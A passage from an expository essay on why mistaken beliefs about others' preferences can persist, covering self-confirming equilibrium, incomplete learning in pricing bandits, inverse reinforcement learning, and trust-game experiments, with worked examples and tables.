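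Their refinement, rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium, limits each player to beliefs under which the others would be acting sensibly. Any strategy that player 1 attributes to player 2 must be a best response for player 2, given player 2's payoffs and some acceptable belief. It must be a best response at every decision point that the strategy itself does not rule out, including those that play never reaches. The strategy must also fit the observed path of play.

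In the trust game, a learner that knew that 80% of partners value its money more than half as much as their own would conclude that 80% would reciprocate, and would trust them. Its pessimism can last only because it does not know their preferences. More errors can therefore persist when a learner does not know others' preferences. This is a problem for the argument that time reveals preferences, because the learner was supposed to discover them by playing but needs to know them to correct its pessimism.

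Fudenberg and Levine give a larger example, which they simplified from a model of taxation by Alberto Alesina and George-Marios Angeletos. A government chooses high or low redistribution, and a representative citizen then decides whether to invest. Under low redistribution, the citizen gets 2 on average by investing and 1 by not investing, and the government gets the same payoff as the citizen. Under high redistribution, the citizen gets 1, less the cost of any investment, and so does not invest. The government then gets 1½, which is the citizen's 1 plus a bonus of ½ for fairness. A government that believes nobody would invest under low redistribution expects only 1 from that policy, so it keeps redistribution high, although low redistribution would bring it 2 on average. Part of what voters believe in this model is self-fulfilling, because high redistribution discourages investment and so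 makes incomes depend mostly on luck. But the belief that investment would stay low under another policy is false, and a government that knew citizens' payoffs would see that under low redistribution they get 2 by investing and only 1 by not investing.

Players who know each other's payoffs can still be wrong about what others would do. In a game that Dekel and colleagues take from Fudenberg and David Kreps, players 1 and 2 can each hand the decision to player 3, who cannot tell which of them did so. Player 1 chooses not to because it expects player 3 to play Right, and player 2 chooses not to because it expects player 3 to play Left. At least one of them is wrong, but neither finds out because neither hands over the decision. If player 3 would prefer the same choice whoever handed it the decision, anyone who knows its payoffs can predict that choice, and the disagreement ends. If its best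 choice depends on who handed it the decision, players 1 and 2 can go on disagreeing about what player 3 would infer. Such disagreements can also lead to outcomes that no Nash equilibrium has. The 1993 paper included a theorem about when this cannot happen, but *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample and proves a replacement that requires a stricter condition on beliefs.

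Dekel and colleagues also let players stop relying on known payoffs after an opponent makes an unexpected move, because the move suggests that the opponent's payoffs are not what everyone thought. A small initial doubt about the payoffs is enough to justify this. Suppose that one partner in a hundred has unusual preferences and always makes a certain move, while an ordinary partner makes it by mistake once in a thousand rounds. After that move, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the partner is unusual, so the learner's knowledge of ordinary partners is a poor guide to what this one will do next.

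When one side knows the other's preferences, the other side's wrong beliefs can last longer. Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games*, describe senders of two equally common types who choose between the signals L and R, and receivers who reply without seeing the type. In the long run L is worth 2 to every sender. One reply to R would give a type 1 sender 5, but receivers never have a reason to make it, and no other reply to R gives any sender more than 1. Senders who do not know the receivers' payoffs sometimes try R. Type 1 senders try it much more often because they hope for the 5, so the receivers learn that R probably comes from type 1. Senders who know the receivers' payoffs don't try R, because they know they won't get the 5. The receivers then never see which type would send R, and they can keep whatever belief they started with.

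Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine cite some laboratory evidence that payoff information matters. In an experiment by Vesna Prasnikar and Alvin Roth, people who knew their opponents' payoffs eventually abandoned a costly pattern of play, while many who did not know them continued it.

### What players observe after each round

Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) describe self-confirming equilibrium as a concept for players who see how the game ended each time. Real players may see more or less than that. *Learning to play Bayesian games*, by Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), examines how the feedback after each round determines which wrong beliefs about types can last. In most of its examples all players move at once, so the others always act, but a player may not learn what they did or why.

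A player in these games has a belief about how common each type is and a conjecture about what each type does. Together they give the frequency with which the player expects to see each action:

expected frequency of an action = sum, over all types, of (believed share of that type × conjectured chance that it takes the action)

If players see only actions, a pair of wrong beliefs can last as long as this sum comes out right.

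| What a player observes after each round | Can a wrong belief about how common the types are last? |
|---|---|
| Everyone's type | No |
| Its own payoff, where every combination of types and actions gives a different one | No, because the payoff reveals the types and actions |
| The others' actions, but not their types or its own payoff | Yes |
| Nothing | Yes, any belief at all |

A player can make good decisions just by seeing others' actions if its payoff depends on those actions and not on the others' types. It then forecasts the actions correctly and responds to them as well as anyone could, even if it is wrong about the types of the players taking them. A learner that always trusts its partners is in this position. From its payoffs of 2 or 0, it learns how often partners reciprocate, but not whether they care about its income or dislike being ahead.

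When types affect the player's own payoff, such errors can greatly reduce that payoff. In one example, a partner has type +1 two thirds of the time and type −1 otherwise. The partner chooses +1 or −1 and receives its type times its action, so its action always matches its type. The learner also chooses +1 or −1, and receives the partner's type times the partner's action times its own. Because the partner's type times its action is always 1, the learner should choose +1 and earn 1 every round. Suppose, however, that the learner sees only the partner's actions, which are +1 two thirds of the time. It may know exactly how common the types are and still think that type −1 always chooses +1, while type +1 tosses a coin. Under that theory, +1 would appear ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × ½ = ⅔ of the time, which matches what the learner sees. But the partner's type times its action would average −⅓, so the learner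 chooses −1, expecting to earn ⅓ a round, and loses 1 every time. It would discover the mistake if it saw its own payoffs.

The pessimist in the trust game can't learn about its partners from the payoffs it sees, because it gets 1 whoever the partner is. It can't learn from the partner's action either, because the partner doesn't act. To correct its belief without trusting anybody, it would have to learn either the partners' preferences or what they would have done if trusted.

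### Errors that correct themselves and errors that do not

Suppose the learner makes the opposite mistake, believing that 80% of partners reciprocate when only 40% do. It trusts, expecting 1.6 a round, but gets 0.8 on average, which is 0.2 less than it would get by not trusting. But it sees the result of every round, so it will soon notice that most partners exploit it.

Fudenberg and Levine draw the same contrast in economic policy. Their example of an error that exposes itself is a dictator's tax on a peasant, who can eat his seed corn, worth 1 to him, or plant it and harvest 4 units. A low tax takes 1 unit of the harvest and a high tax takes all 4. The dictator has promised to set the high tax only in wartime, and war comes half the time, so the peasant plants because he keeps 1½ on average. The dictator collects 2½ on average. An econometrician notices that high taxes bring in 4 and low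 taxes 1, and recommends high taxes all the time. When the peasant learns of the new policy, he eats his seed, and revenue falls to zero. This is an instance of the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's warning that a relationship estimated under one policy may break down under another. The dictator discovers the error by following the advice, whereas a government that rejects a good policy because it wrongly expects a bad result does not see the outcome that would correct it.

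To measure the difference, Fudenberg and Levine simulated a decision-maker with a familiar action that pays 0 and a new one that pays +1 or −1 with unknown odds. They scored the share of time it spent on the better action, giving earlier rounds more weight according to the discount factor. A score of 1 means it did as well as if it had known the odds from the start.

| Expected average payoff of the new action | True average payoff | Score with discount factor 0.5 | Score with discount factor 0.9 |
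|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | 0.51 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Optimists always learn, though they lose some payoff in the early rounds. Impatient pessimists never try the new action and score nothing. A patient pessimist whose expectations are only slightly too low may try it deliberately, and then does better than the corresponding optimist because the action it learns from is also the better one. If its expectations are low enough, even a patient pessimist never tries the new action.

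As a result, the errors that remain after a long time will not be a fair sample of those that people began with. If half of a population starts out too trusting and half too suspicious, experience will correct most of the first group but leave much of the second uncorrected. Some of the remaining suspicion is harmless. A learner who believes that 40% of others are trustworthy, when 45% are, would not trust them even if it knew the true share. The error is harmful when the learner believes the share is below one half and it is actually above.

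### Accidents, newcomers and other people's experience

People sometimes trust others by mistake, newcomers try things that their elders have given up, and people tell each other what they have learned. Each of these can supply the missing observations, but only under certain conditions.

Mistakes can correct a wrong belief if they keep happening and the learner pays attention to the results. Suppose the pessimist trusts by mistake once in a hundred rounds, and holds its belief as firmly as if it had seen four out of ten partners reciprocate. About four mistakes, or around 400 rounds, will typically raise its estimate above one half, after which it trusts on purpose and learns quickly. If it holds the belief as firmly as if it had seen 40 out of 100, it needs about 34 mistakes, or 3,400 rounds, and forgoes some 2,000 units of payoff in that time. Beliefs about situations two steps from normal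 play take much longer to correct, because reaching them may require two mistakes together, which at this rate happens once in ten thousand rounds.

The accident must also resemble the choice that the learner is wondering about. A partner that repays deliberate trust may exploit trust given by accident. Fudenberg and Levine construct a case in which accidental evidence makes a wrong belief look better supported. An international agency sets policy for two countries that want investment from the same company. Each unit invested is worth 3 in total under a monopoly and 4 under competition, but the company earns more from a monopoly. The agency has both countries grant the company a monopoly. Occasionally one government refuses, and the company moves all its investment to the other country. The agency's data therefore show a welfare of 0 in a country without a monopoly, against an average of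 3.3 in a country with one. If neither country granted a monopoly, the company would have nowhere better to go, and welfare would be 4 in each. The agency needs to know what happens when both countries change their policy, but the refusals usually show only what happens when one does. If each government refused independently 10% of the time, both would refuse at once only 1% of the time, so the agency would get the evidence it needs slowly.

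Newcomers are a more dependable source of tests. Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*, model populations in which young players do not yet know how others will respond. If these players are patient, they have good reason to send signals that established players no longer send, so somebody is always experimenting as long as new players keep arriving. But each player sees only the outcomes of its own games. In the trust game, a newcomer that trusts people discovers that the true figure is 80% and gives its partners some practice in being trusted, while the old pessimist learns nothing. The error disappears as pessimists leave the population, even though none of them change their minds. This still requires newcomers to be patient and open-minded when they arrive. A newcomer that has adopted the 40% estimate from older players and cares only about the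 current round will behave as they do.

The pessimist could learn from the newcomers if everyone's results were public. A record showing that 80% of trusted partners reciprocate would correct the pessimist's belief without requiring it to trust anyone, if it believed the record applied to its own case. But it might suspect that the others choose their partners well, or that partners treat agents like it worse.

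Dekel and colleagues (2004) give an example of such a belief. Each day, a player is either brave or timid and can go in or stay out. Staying out gives a payoff of 0. The payoff from going in depends on which of two equally likely events happens. It is 1 or 2 if the player is brave, and 2 or −1 if the player is timid. A timid player should therefore go in, for an average payoff of ½. The player always goes in when brave, and so learns how often each event happens on those days. But it can still believe that the bad event always happens when it is timid, in which case it stays out on those days and never tests the belief. To rule this out, the player has to assume that the event does not depend on whether it is brave or timid.

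The player does not need that assumption if the outcome depends on another agent that cannot see whether the player is brave or timid. That agent cannot treat the two differently, so what the player learns on its brave days also holds on its timid ones. But a player that is always timid has no brave days to learn from, and if it sees only its own results, it can stay out forever.

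## When a rational learner stops experimenting

The pessimist in the last section cared only about the current round and never met the same partner twice. A learner that expects to deal with one partner for years has more reason to test its beliefs, because what it discovers now can raise its payoff in every later round. Premise 3 depends on this reason being strong enough to keep the learner experimenting. It often is, but a learner that correctly weighs the likely gains and losses can still stop experimenting while uncertain, or never start.

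### The value of a single trial

Suppose that a permanent partner always acts on its type, so that it either reciprocates every time or exploits every time. A single act of trust then reveals the type. Let *p* be the probability that the learner gives to a reciprocating partner, and *d* the learner's discount factor. A payoff of 1 in every round, starting now, is worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + … = 1/(1 − *d*). The learner can compare two plans:

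- Never trust. This is worth 1/(1 − *d*).
- Trust once, and continue only if the partner reciprocates. With probability *p* the learner gets 2 in every round, which is worth 2/(1 − *d*). Otherwise it gets 0 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth *d*/(1 − *d*).

After multiplying everything by 1 − *d*, the trial is worthwhile if 2*p* + (1 − *p*)*d* is greater than 1, or equivalently if

*p* > (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*)

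| Discount factor | Lowest probability of reciprocation that justifies a trial |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% |

A learner with a discount factor of 0.9 that starts with a 5% belief that its partner will reciprocate should therefore never try trusting. It estimates that never trusting is worth 10 and trying is worth 9.55. Nothing happens in the first round to change its mind, so it makes the same choice in every later round. If the partner would have reciprocated, the relationship could have been worth 20.

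Choosing not to experiment is hard to call a mistake. Among twenty such learners whose 5% estimate is accurate, one has a partner who would reciprocate. If all twenty experimented, that one would gain 10 and the other nineteen would lose 1 each, for a net loss of 9. The group does better if nobody experiments, but then the learner with the reciprocating partner cannot find out that it is the exception.

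A more patient learner, with a discount factor above about 0.947, should try even at a probability of 5%. Any probability above zero justifies a trial if the discount factor is high enough, but a learner with a given discount factor below 1 should not try if the probability is too low. The decision also depends on the size of the possible loss. If exploitation cost the learner ten units instead of one, a learner with a discount factor of 0.9 would need a probability above 50% instead of 9.1%.

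### Giving up after bad luck

When partners make mistakes, a learner can no longer tell from one trial whether its partner is fair-minded, and a learner that starts out willing to experiment can give up on a fair-minded partner. In the example from the first section, a fair-minded partner reciprocates 80% of the time and a selfish one 40%. The learner starts at odds of 1 to 4 that its partner is fair-minded. If it cares only about the current round, it declines to trust, but with a discount factor of 0.9 it should try trusting.

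If the partner exploits it in that first trial, the odds fall to 1 to 12, a probability of about 8%. Calculating the value of every possible continuation shows that another trial is then no longer worthwhile, although it would have been at 1 to 9. The learner stops trusting, so its odds stay at 1 to 12 for good. A fair-minded partner exploits the learner by mistake in the first trial 20% of the time. The learner permanently abandons a fair-minded partner about 29% of the time, including cases where the mistakes come later.

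Economists call this outcome incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, introduced the topic to economics with a seller who does not know how customers respond to different prices. The "bandit" is a slot machine, and a gambler who faces several with unknown odds has to choose between playing the one that has paid best so far and learning more about the others. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, summarise Rothschild as showing that a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices may never learn the true demand, even when following the best possible policy.

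Having a finite set of options helps produce this result. Loertscher and McLennan (2020) point out in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* that when options are discrete, any experiment may require giving up at least some minimum amount of expected payoff. This is true in the trust game, because the learner can't trust its partner just a little. Even if the learner has a small doubt, the smallest available test may require giving up too much to be worthwhile.

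### A price that reveals nothing

A seller that can change its price by any amount can make its experiments as cheap as it likes. Unlike the learner that withholds trust, it also observes how customers respond in every round, but it may still learn nothing.

Suppose the seller considers two hypotheses about its customers' preferences and thinks they are equally likely. At price *x*, customers buy an average of 7.5 − 0.5*x* units under the first hypothesis and 12.5 − 1.5*x* under the second. The seller therefore expects to sell 10 − *x* units and earn *x*(10 − *x*), which is greatest at a price of 5.

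| Average sales at price *x* | Sales at a price of 5 | Best price | Revenue at the best price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 − 0.5*x* | 5 | 7.50 | 28.1 |
| 12.5 − 1.5*x* | 5 | 4.17 | 26.0 |

Both hypotheses predict sales of 5 at this price. If random variation around the average is also the same under both, every sales figure has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the seller still considers the hypotheses equally likely after ten thousand rounds. It earns 25 a round, as it expected, but could have earned 28.1 or 26.0, depending on which hypothesis is true. A price of 7 would produce sales of 4 from one kind of customer and 2 from the other, so the two are not observationally equivalent, but the seller has no immediate reason to charge that price.

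This seller starts with exactly the belief that makes the uninformative price look best, but Harrison and colleagues show that a seller can also approach such a belief from a different starting point. In their example, a customer buys at price *x* with probability 1.4 − 0.9*x* or 0.8 − 0.3*x*. The two curves agree at a price of 1, and a seller that maximises immediate revenue charges that price when it gives the second curve a probability of two thirds. Suppose it starts at one half. As its belief approaches two thirds, its price approaches 1, so it learns less from each sale or refusal and its belief moves in smaller steps. Harrison and colleagues prove that with straight-line demand curves the belief can never cross that point.

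If the second curve is true, the seller never learns it, because the seller's belief would have to pass two thirds to reach certainty. If the first is true, the belief can fall to zero, but it has a one in two chance of settling at two thirds instead. A seller that starts at even odds therefore fails to learn three times out of four. In simulations of 500 rounds, Harrison and colleagues found an average loss equal to about 27 rounds of the best possible revenue, and the loss kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

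A seller that ignores the value of information can still avoid getting stuck. Harrison and colleagues also simulate a pair of S-shaped demand curves, where the most profitable price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief changes. The uninformative price of 0.95 falls between these two prices, so the seller never charges it and learns quickly. But examples with a trap were typical in their experiments with several families of demand curves.

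Firms seem to price this way. *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2014) cites a Boston Consulting Group report, according to which pricing executives usually do not experiment, and adds that banks often keep the interest rate on a consumer loan fixed for long periods. A bank that does this knows very accurately how many customers accept that rate, but may know little about how they would respond to any other.

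### How far patience helps

A seller that cares about the future has a reason to move away from 5. In the example above, changing the price by an amount *e* reduces expected revenue by *e*² in that round. In return, the two hypotheses now predict sales that differ by *e*. If sales vary randomly with a standard deviation of *s*, and the variation follows a bell curve, the seller's belief shifts enough to raise its expected revenue in each later round by about 0.39*e*²/*s*², for small *e*. A single experiment therefore pays for itself if

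*d*/(1 − *d*) > 2.56*s*²

With a standard deviation of 2, the discount factor must be above about 0.91 for an experiment to be worthwhile. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the price change. A smaller experiment costs less, but its benefit shrinks in the same proportion, so a seller can't make an unprofitable small experiment profitable by shrinking it further. A series of experiments may be worthwhile at a somewhat lower discount factor, since this calculation counts only the benefit of one.

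Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, study a decision-maker who takes into account what it will learn from each action. They find that, under general conditions, its beliefs settle down in the long run, but not always on the truth, even when it follows the best policy. So a learner cannot assume that its beliefs are correct because they have stopped changing.

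McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, had already found such a case with two straight-line demand curves and a continuous range of prices. As Loertscher and McLennan explain, the hard part was showing that the seller can still fail to learn the truth when it values future revenue. McLennan showed that, for some pairs of curves and for discount factors from zero up to some positive level, the seller's belief never crosses the point where the uninformative price looks best if the seller prices optimally. If the truth lies on the other side of that point, the seller's belief cannot reach it.

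Loertscher and McLennan later showed that a trap can also attract the learner's belief without being a barrier. Suppose that good and bad news are equally likely, and that one increases the belief's distance from the trap by half while the other halves it. After one of each, the distance is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times what it was. Because each step is proportional to the current distance, the belief tends to close in on the trap even though its average change is zero. This version works with any finite number of hypotheses.

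Their results also indicate when such a trap can exist:

- The news has to move beliefs mainly towards or away from the trap. With three or more hypotheses it can also move them sideways. If there is enough sideways movement, the learner has no chance of settling at the trap.
- The discount factor has to be low enough. Loertscher and McLennan prove that a trap for a learner that ignores the future also exists at small positive discount factors. Near 1, it is generally a bad idea to choose an action that is almost uninformative, so a patient learner jumps from one side of it to the other.
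- An action has to exist that gives the same results under every hypothesis. With only two possible outcomes, such as a sale and a refusal, this happens easily. With more outcomes, the hypotheses would have to agree about the probability of each, which would normally be a coincidence.

Long relationships are an exception to that last point, because a habit can make an action uninformative. Suppose two agents have dealt with each other in the same way for years, perhaps because a law or contract required it. By then, the learner has rejected every hypothesis that predicted something different under those terms. The remaining hypotheses all predict the same outcome if the habit continues, but they can differ about anything else. When the agents become free to change their terms, continuing the habit is therefore the action that can teach them least. The number of past rounds is a poor measure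 here of how much the learner knows about its partner.

Fudenberg and Levine obtained a more favourable result for patient players in "Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium". In their model, players meet a new opponent each round and are replaced by newcomers after a limited number of rounds. The newcomers' initial beliefs do not rule out any way that opponents might play. If players live for many rounds, play comes close to a self-confirming equilibrium. If they are also very patient, it comes close to a Nash equilibrium, because young players find it worthwhile to test even options that look unpromising.

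This result is about populations, so it is less reassuring for a learner with one permanent partner. Each of Fudenberg and Levine's players eventually stops experimenting, some with wrong beliefs after bad luck, but new players replace them and test the same options again. In a permanent relationship, no new player arrives to repeat the test. The result also concerns how people play, and partners with different preferences can play the same way, as the second section explained.

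### Forcing variation

A learner can avoid these traps by committing to vary its actions regardless of what its current beliefs recommend. Harrison and colleagues test two such rules on their seller. One forbids any price within a certain distance of the uninformative price. The other lets the seller charge whatever price looks best until its belief comes close to the trap, then requires a fixed experimental price.

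| Rule | Average loss, in rounds of the best possible revenue |
|---|---|
| Forbid prices within 0.05 of the uninformative price | 39.6 over 10,000 rounds |
| Forbid prices within 0.20 of it | 6.9 over 10,000 rounds |
| Charge 0.50 whenever the belief is within 0.30 of the trap | 4.1 over 2,000 rounds |

Under both rules, the total loss stays below a fixed limit however long the seller continues. A lender with hundreds of customers a day would make up the loss from the last rule in minutes. A wide ban loses slightly more at first than a narrow one, 0.8 rounds against 0.6 in the first ten, but it soon makes up the difference.

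These rules require the seller to know where the trap is, which is easy only because the seller has just two hypotheses. Keskin and Zeevi consider a seller that knows demand follows a straight line but doesn't know the line's height or slope, so it has infinitely many hypotheses. They prove that the smallest possible worst-case loss grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. With a hundred times as many rounds, the total loss is about ten times as large, so the average loss per round falls to about a tenth. *Multi-Product Dynamic Pricing in High-Dimensions with Heterogeneous Price Sensitivity* (2019) gives an intuitive reason for the square root. A seller that learns quickly has to avoid uninformative prices, and it loses revenue if one of them is the best price.

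A seller can lose much less if it already knows one point on the demand line. Keskin and Zeevi show that if the seller knows average sales at one established price, the smallest possible loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so each tenfold increase in rounds adds about the same amount to the loss. A seller that has charged 5 for years is in roughly this position. It could not identify the true demand curve from its long record, but that record makes the first departure from 5 much more informative.

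den Boer (2013), in *Dynamic Pricing and Learning*, describes a policy that he developed with Bert Zwart. A seller that always charges the best price according to its latest estimates has some chance of never finding the right one. Under den Boer and Zwart's policy, the seller instead charges the nearest price that keeps its past prices sufficiently spread out. The required spread is carefully chosen so that the price still converges to the best one, and the loss can be made to grow at a rate arbitrarily close to the lowest that any policy can achieve.

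Keskin and Zeevi describe a simpler approach by Josef Broder and Paat Rusmevichientong, which divides time into cycles of increasing length and puts a few experiments at the start of each. A pessimist in the trust game could do much the same by trusting in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on. In a million rounds it would trust seven times, and lose at most seven units even if its partner always exploited it. As long as the trials never stop, evidence about a partner with stable behaviour keeps accumulating, but at this pace it would take an extremely long time to judge an error-prone partner.

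A learner must also vary its actions in the right ways. Keskin and Zeevi find that a seller with several products has to move its prices in different directions to learn demand. A café that always raises or lowers the prices of tea and coffee together will learn how customers respond to joint changes, but not how many would switch from one drink to the other. Similarly, a learner that varies only how often it trusts its partner may never learn what the partner would do if the stakes were higher.

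Sometimes changing circumstances lead a learner to vary its actions without deliberately experimenting. Den Boer finds that a seller that sets prices without considering what it will learn from them can do very well when it has a limited stock to sell within a season. The best price then depends on the remaining stock and time, so the seller keeps changing its price and sees how customers respond. Two partners whose circumstances change often may likewise learn more about each other than two in a stable routine.

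### Whether a learner should accept the cost

The learner at 5% may still have been right to stop, because these results weight losses in all rounds equally, whereas the learner in the trust game values each round at 0.9 of the one before. Harrison and colleagues note that discounting is crucial to McLennan's result. By the learner's own estimate, a rule that forced it to try once would lower the value of the relationship from 10 to 9.55.

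*Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) offers a reason to accept such a cost. The optimal policy performs best on average over all the demand curves the seller considered possible, weighted by their initial probabilities. But the seller faces only one of these curves, and may care more about its performance on that one than about the average. It might then prefer a policy that guarantees it will learn the true curve, even if that policy does slightly worse on average.

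This argument is strongest when the initial probabilities are little more than guesses. A learner with good evidence that only 5% of partners reciprocate has no reason to accept an expected loss of 0.45 on a trial. But if it picked 5% without much thought, that estimate is a weak basis for a decision it will never have reason to review. In the trust game, a trial can lose at most 1 and could gain 10, so even a modest suspicion that the estimate is too low would justify trying.

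### Choosing situations that separate preferences

Random variation is an inefficient way to learn because many of the situations it produces don't distinguish between the remaining hypotheses. A learner that can choose the situation can do better. For example, in the second section, a single choice between two ways of dividing money distinguished between two partners that had behaved identically throughout the trust game.

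*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) covers a learner that tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Amin and Singh separate two causes of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity, which they regard as superficial, arises because the same preferences can be written in different ways. Experimental ambiguity arises from seeing the agent in too few environments, and the learner can remove it by observing the agent in more environments of its choosing. The number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem and the desired precision.

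A learner may need only a few offers if it chooses them well. Suppose the partner values each unit of the learner's money at an unknown fraction *a* of a unit of its own. The learner asks it to pay 0.5 so that the learner receives 1. The partner accepts if *a* is above 0.5 and refuses if it is below. The next price is 0.75 if the partner accepted and 0.25 if it refused, and each further offer halves the remaining range. After ten offers, the learner knows *a* to within 0.001. If it had repeated the first offer ten thousand times instead, it would have learned only whether *a* is above or below 0.5.

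Real learners can rarely create any situation they like, and may see only a few decisions in each. For such learners, Amin and Singh propose a method that repeatedly picks, from the available environments, the one expected to rule out the most remaining reward functions. In a simple maze, it did much better than methods that watched the agent in a single environment. It depends on the agent having the same preferences in every environment, and on the learner knowing how those preferences lead to choices. If the agent finds an unusual offer confusing or insulting, its response may be a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary dealings.

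Interaction alone does not replace a variety of environments. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a human and a machine act in the same environment, and the human can try to show the machine what they want. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the two share only one environment, so the human's preferences remain ambiguous. Even a willing human can't demonstrate a preference between two outcomes if the environment never offers a choice between them.

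A learner may be able to create some variety through its own behaviour. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021) study a learner and a human who share a reward function that the learner does not know. The human responds to the learner's policy, though not always in the best way, so each policy puts the human in a different situation. By changing its policy, the learner can see how the human acts in several situations. Büning and colleagues also prove that some environments are ideal for learning the reward.

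To experiment, the learner may have to choose a policy that is worse for both itself and the human in the short run. But because the human wants the same outcomes as the learner, they also benefit later if the learner understands their preferences, and they have no motive to mislead it. A partner with different interests may recognise an unusual offer as a test and choose a response based on what the learner will conclude from it.

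## Experiments on people who keep wrong beliefs about others

In theory, people can keep a wrong belief about others forever because their own choices stop them from seeing the evidence against it. To show that this happens outside a model, an experimenter has to know the truth, measure what participants believe, and vary what they see while keeping everything else the same. Few studies do all three, and people may be wrong about each other for reasons other than missing evidence.

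### Trusting strangers on video

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, put people in much the same position as the pessimist in the trust game. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each of them with money. Dean's *The Trust Gap*, a psychologist's summary, reports 120 participants, 56 videos and these stakes: a participant could keep €7.50 or hand it over, in which case it grew to €30 and the stranger chose whether to return half. Trusting therefore paid on average if the stranger was more than 50% likely to return half.

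Eighty percent of the strangers were willing to share, so trusting was worth €12 on average. Participants estimated that only 52% were willing. They underestimated this percentage even when they could earn money for accuracy, which suggests they were not just answering carelessly.

One group of participants learned what every stranger had decided, whether or not they had trusted that stranger. A second group learned it only after trusting, as people usually do in life, and a third never learned it. The first group raised their estimate to 71% and trusted 70% of the time, while the other two remained more cynical. Everyone played the same game with the same kind of strangers, so the difference must come from the feedback.

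It is a little surprising that feedback after trusting did not help more, since someone who trusted half of the strangers would have seen about 22 of those 28 share the money. But participants chose whom to trust after watching the videos, so they could credit the good results to their own judgement of faces. They could still believe that only a quarter of the people they had turned down would have shared. Nothing they saw would contradict that belief, which would put their overall estimate at about 52%.

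Full feedback reduced the gap between the estimate and the truth from 28 points to nine, so missing feedback does not account for all of the error.

The finding seems to have had no direct replication. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* describes a follow-up that Fetchenhauer and colleagues designed using repeated trust games. They predicted that trust and trustworthiness would both rise steadily if players learned how trusting and trustworthy their partners were, and would both fall steadily if players learned neither. Such a fall would be more serious than the error in the video study, because the partners' actual behaviour would get worse too.

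In other experiments with repeated trust games, experience reduced the influence of initial impressions. In *Ethnic discrimination unlearned* (2023), participants rated photographs of White-Dutch and Moroccan men for trustworthiness and then played many rounds with them. In each ethnic group, some partners reciprocated on 75% of trials and others on 25%. Participants saw no response when they declined to invest, but experience still reduced their ethnic bias in trust. *A Negative Reputation Reduces Trust Despite Trustworthy Behavior* (2025) likewise found that players soon adjusted to what their partners did, so a bad reputation had only a small effect on how often they trusted overall.

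Players in these games met the same partners repeatedly, so a player who trusted a partner a few times early on could learn a good deal. Dunning and colleagues found that people follow a norm that makes them reluctant to insult strangers by withholding trust. This norm may help, because people who trust out of politeness collect evidence that they would not have sought based on their own estimates.

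### Why bad impressions outlast good ones

A group of people can become too pessimistic about others even if none of them started out pessimistic. *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (Denrell, 2005) explains this with a sampling model, which treats each meeting with a person as a sample of what that person is like. People are more likely to meet someone again if their impression so far is good, so a bad experience reduces the chance of another meeting that could improve the impression.

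In a simple example of the effect, meetings with a colleague are equally likely to be pleasant (+1) or unpleasant (−1), so an accurate impression would be 0. After each meeting, a person's new impression is the average of the old one and the latest experience. People meet the colleague every day if their impression is favourable and less often if it is unfavourable.

| Daily chance of a meeting while the impression is unfavourable | Share of days on which the impression is unfavourable | Average impression |
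|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | −0.41 |
| 50% | 67% | −0.17 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 |

The people in this example treat good and bad experiences the same way, and each meeting is as likely to leave a good impression as a bad one. But a good impression lasts until the next day's meeting, while a bad one lasts ten days on average if the chance of meeting after a bad one is 10% a day. So on any given day, most of them think badly of a colleague who is no worse than average.

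The table also illustrates Denrell's point about exposure. People who can avoid each other keep their unfair impressions, while people who share an office correct theirs because they keep meeting whatever they think of each other. Denrell uses this to explain why people tend to think better of those who live or work close by, and why they often judge members of other groups more harshly than members of their own.

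Sampling could explain patterns that psychologists had already observed, but so could prejudice or a tendency to give bad news more weight. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would have to vary how often people meet without changing anything else. Forcing people to keep meeting should remove most of the pattern if sampling is the cause, but the pattern should persist through any number of meetings if people give bad news more weight.

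### A signalling game with fixed or changing types

In *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment*, Fudenberg and Vespa (2019) changed who had the chance to correct a belief without changing the payoffs or the behaviour the belief was about. They invited 300 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to play a game for 120 rounds, with a new random partner each round.

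Half of the students were senders. Each sender had a type, Red or Blue, and chose whether to stay out or go in. If the sender went in, the receiver chose a square or a triangle without seeing the sender's type, and that choice determined the payoffs. At the end, each student received the dollar amount from one randomly selected round.

| Sender's type | Stays out | Goes in, receiver picks square | Goes in, receiver picks triangle |
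|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $15 | $20 | $16 |
| Blue | $15 | $18 | $5 |

A Red sender should always go in. A Blue sender who cares only about average earnings should go in if the chance of a square is above 10/13 (about 77%). Receivers earn more from squares when at least a third of the senders they face are Red. Half of all senders were Red, so receivers did earn more from squares, but the senders didn't know this because Fudenberg and Vespa told nobody the other side's payoffs.

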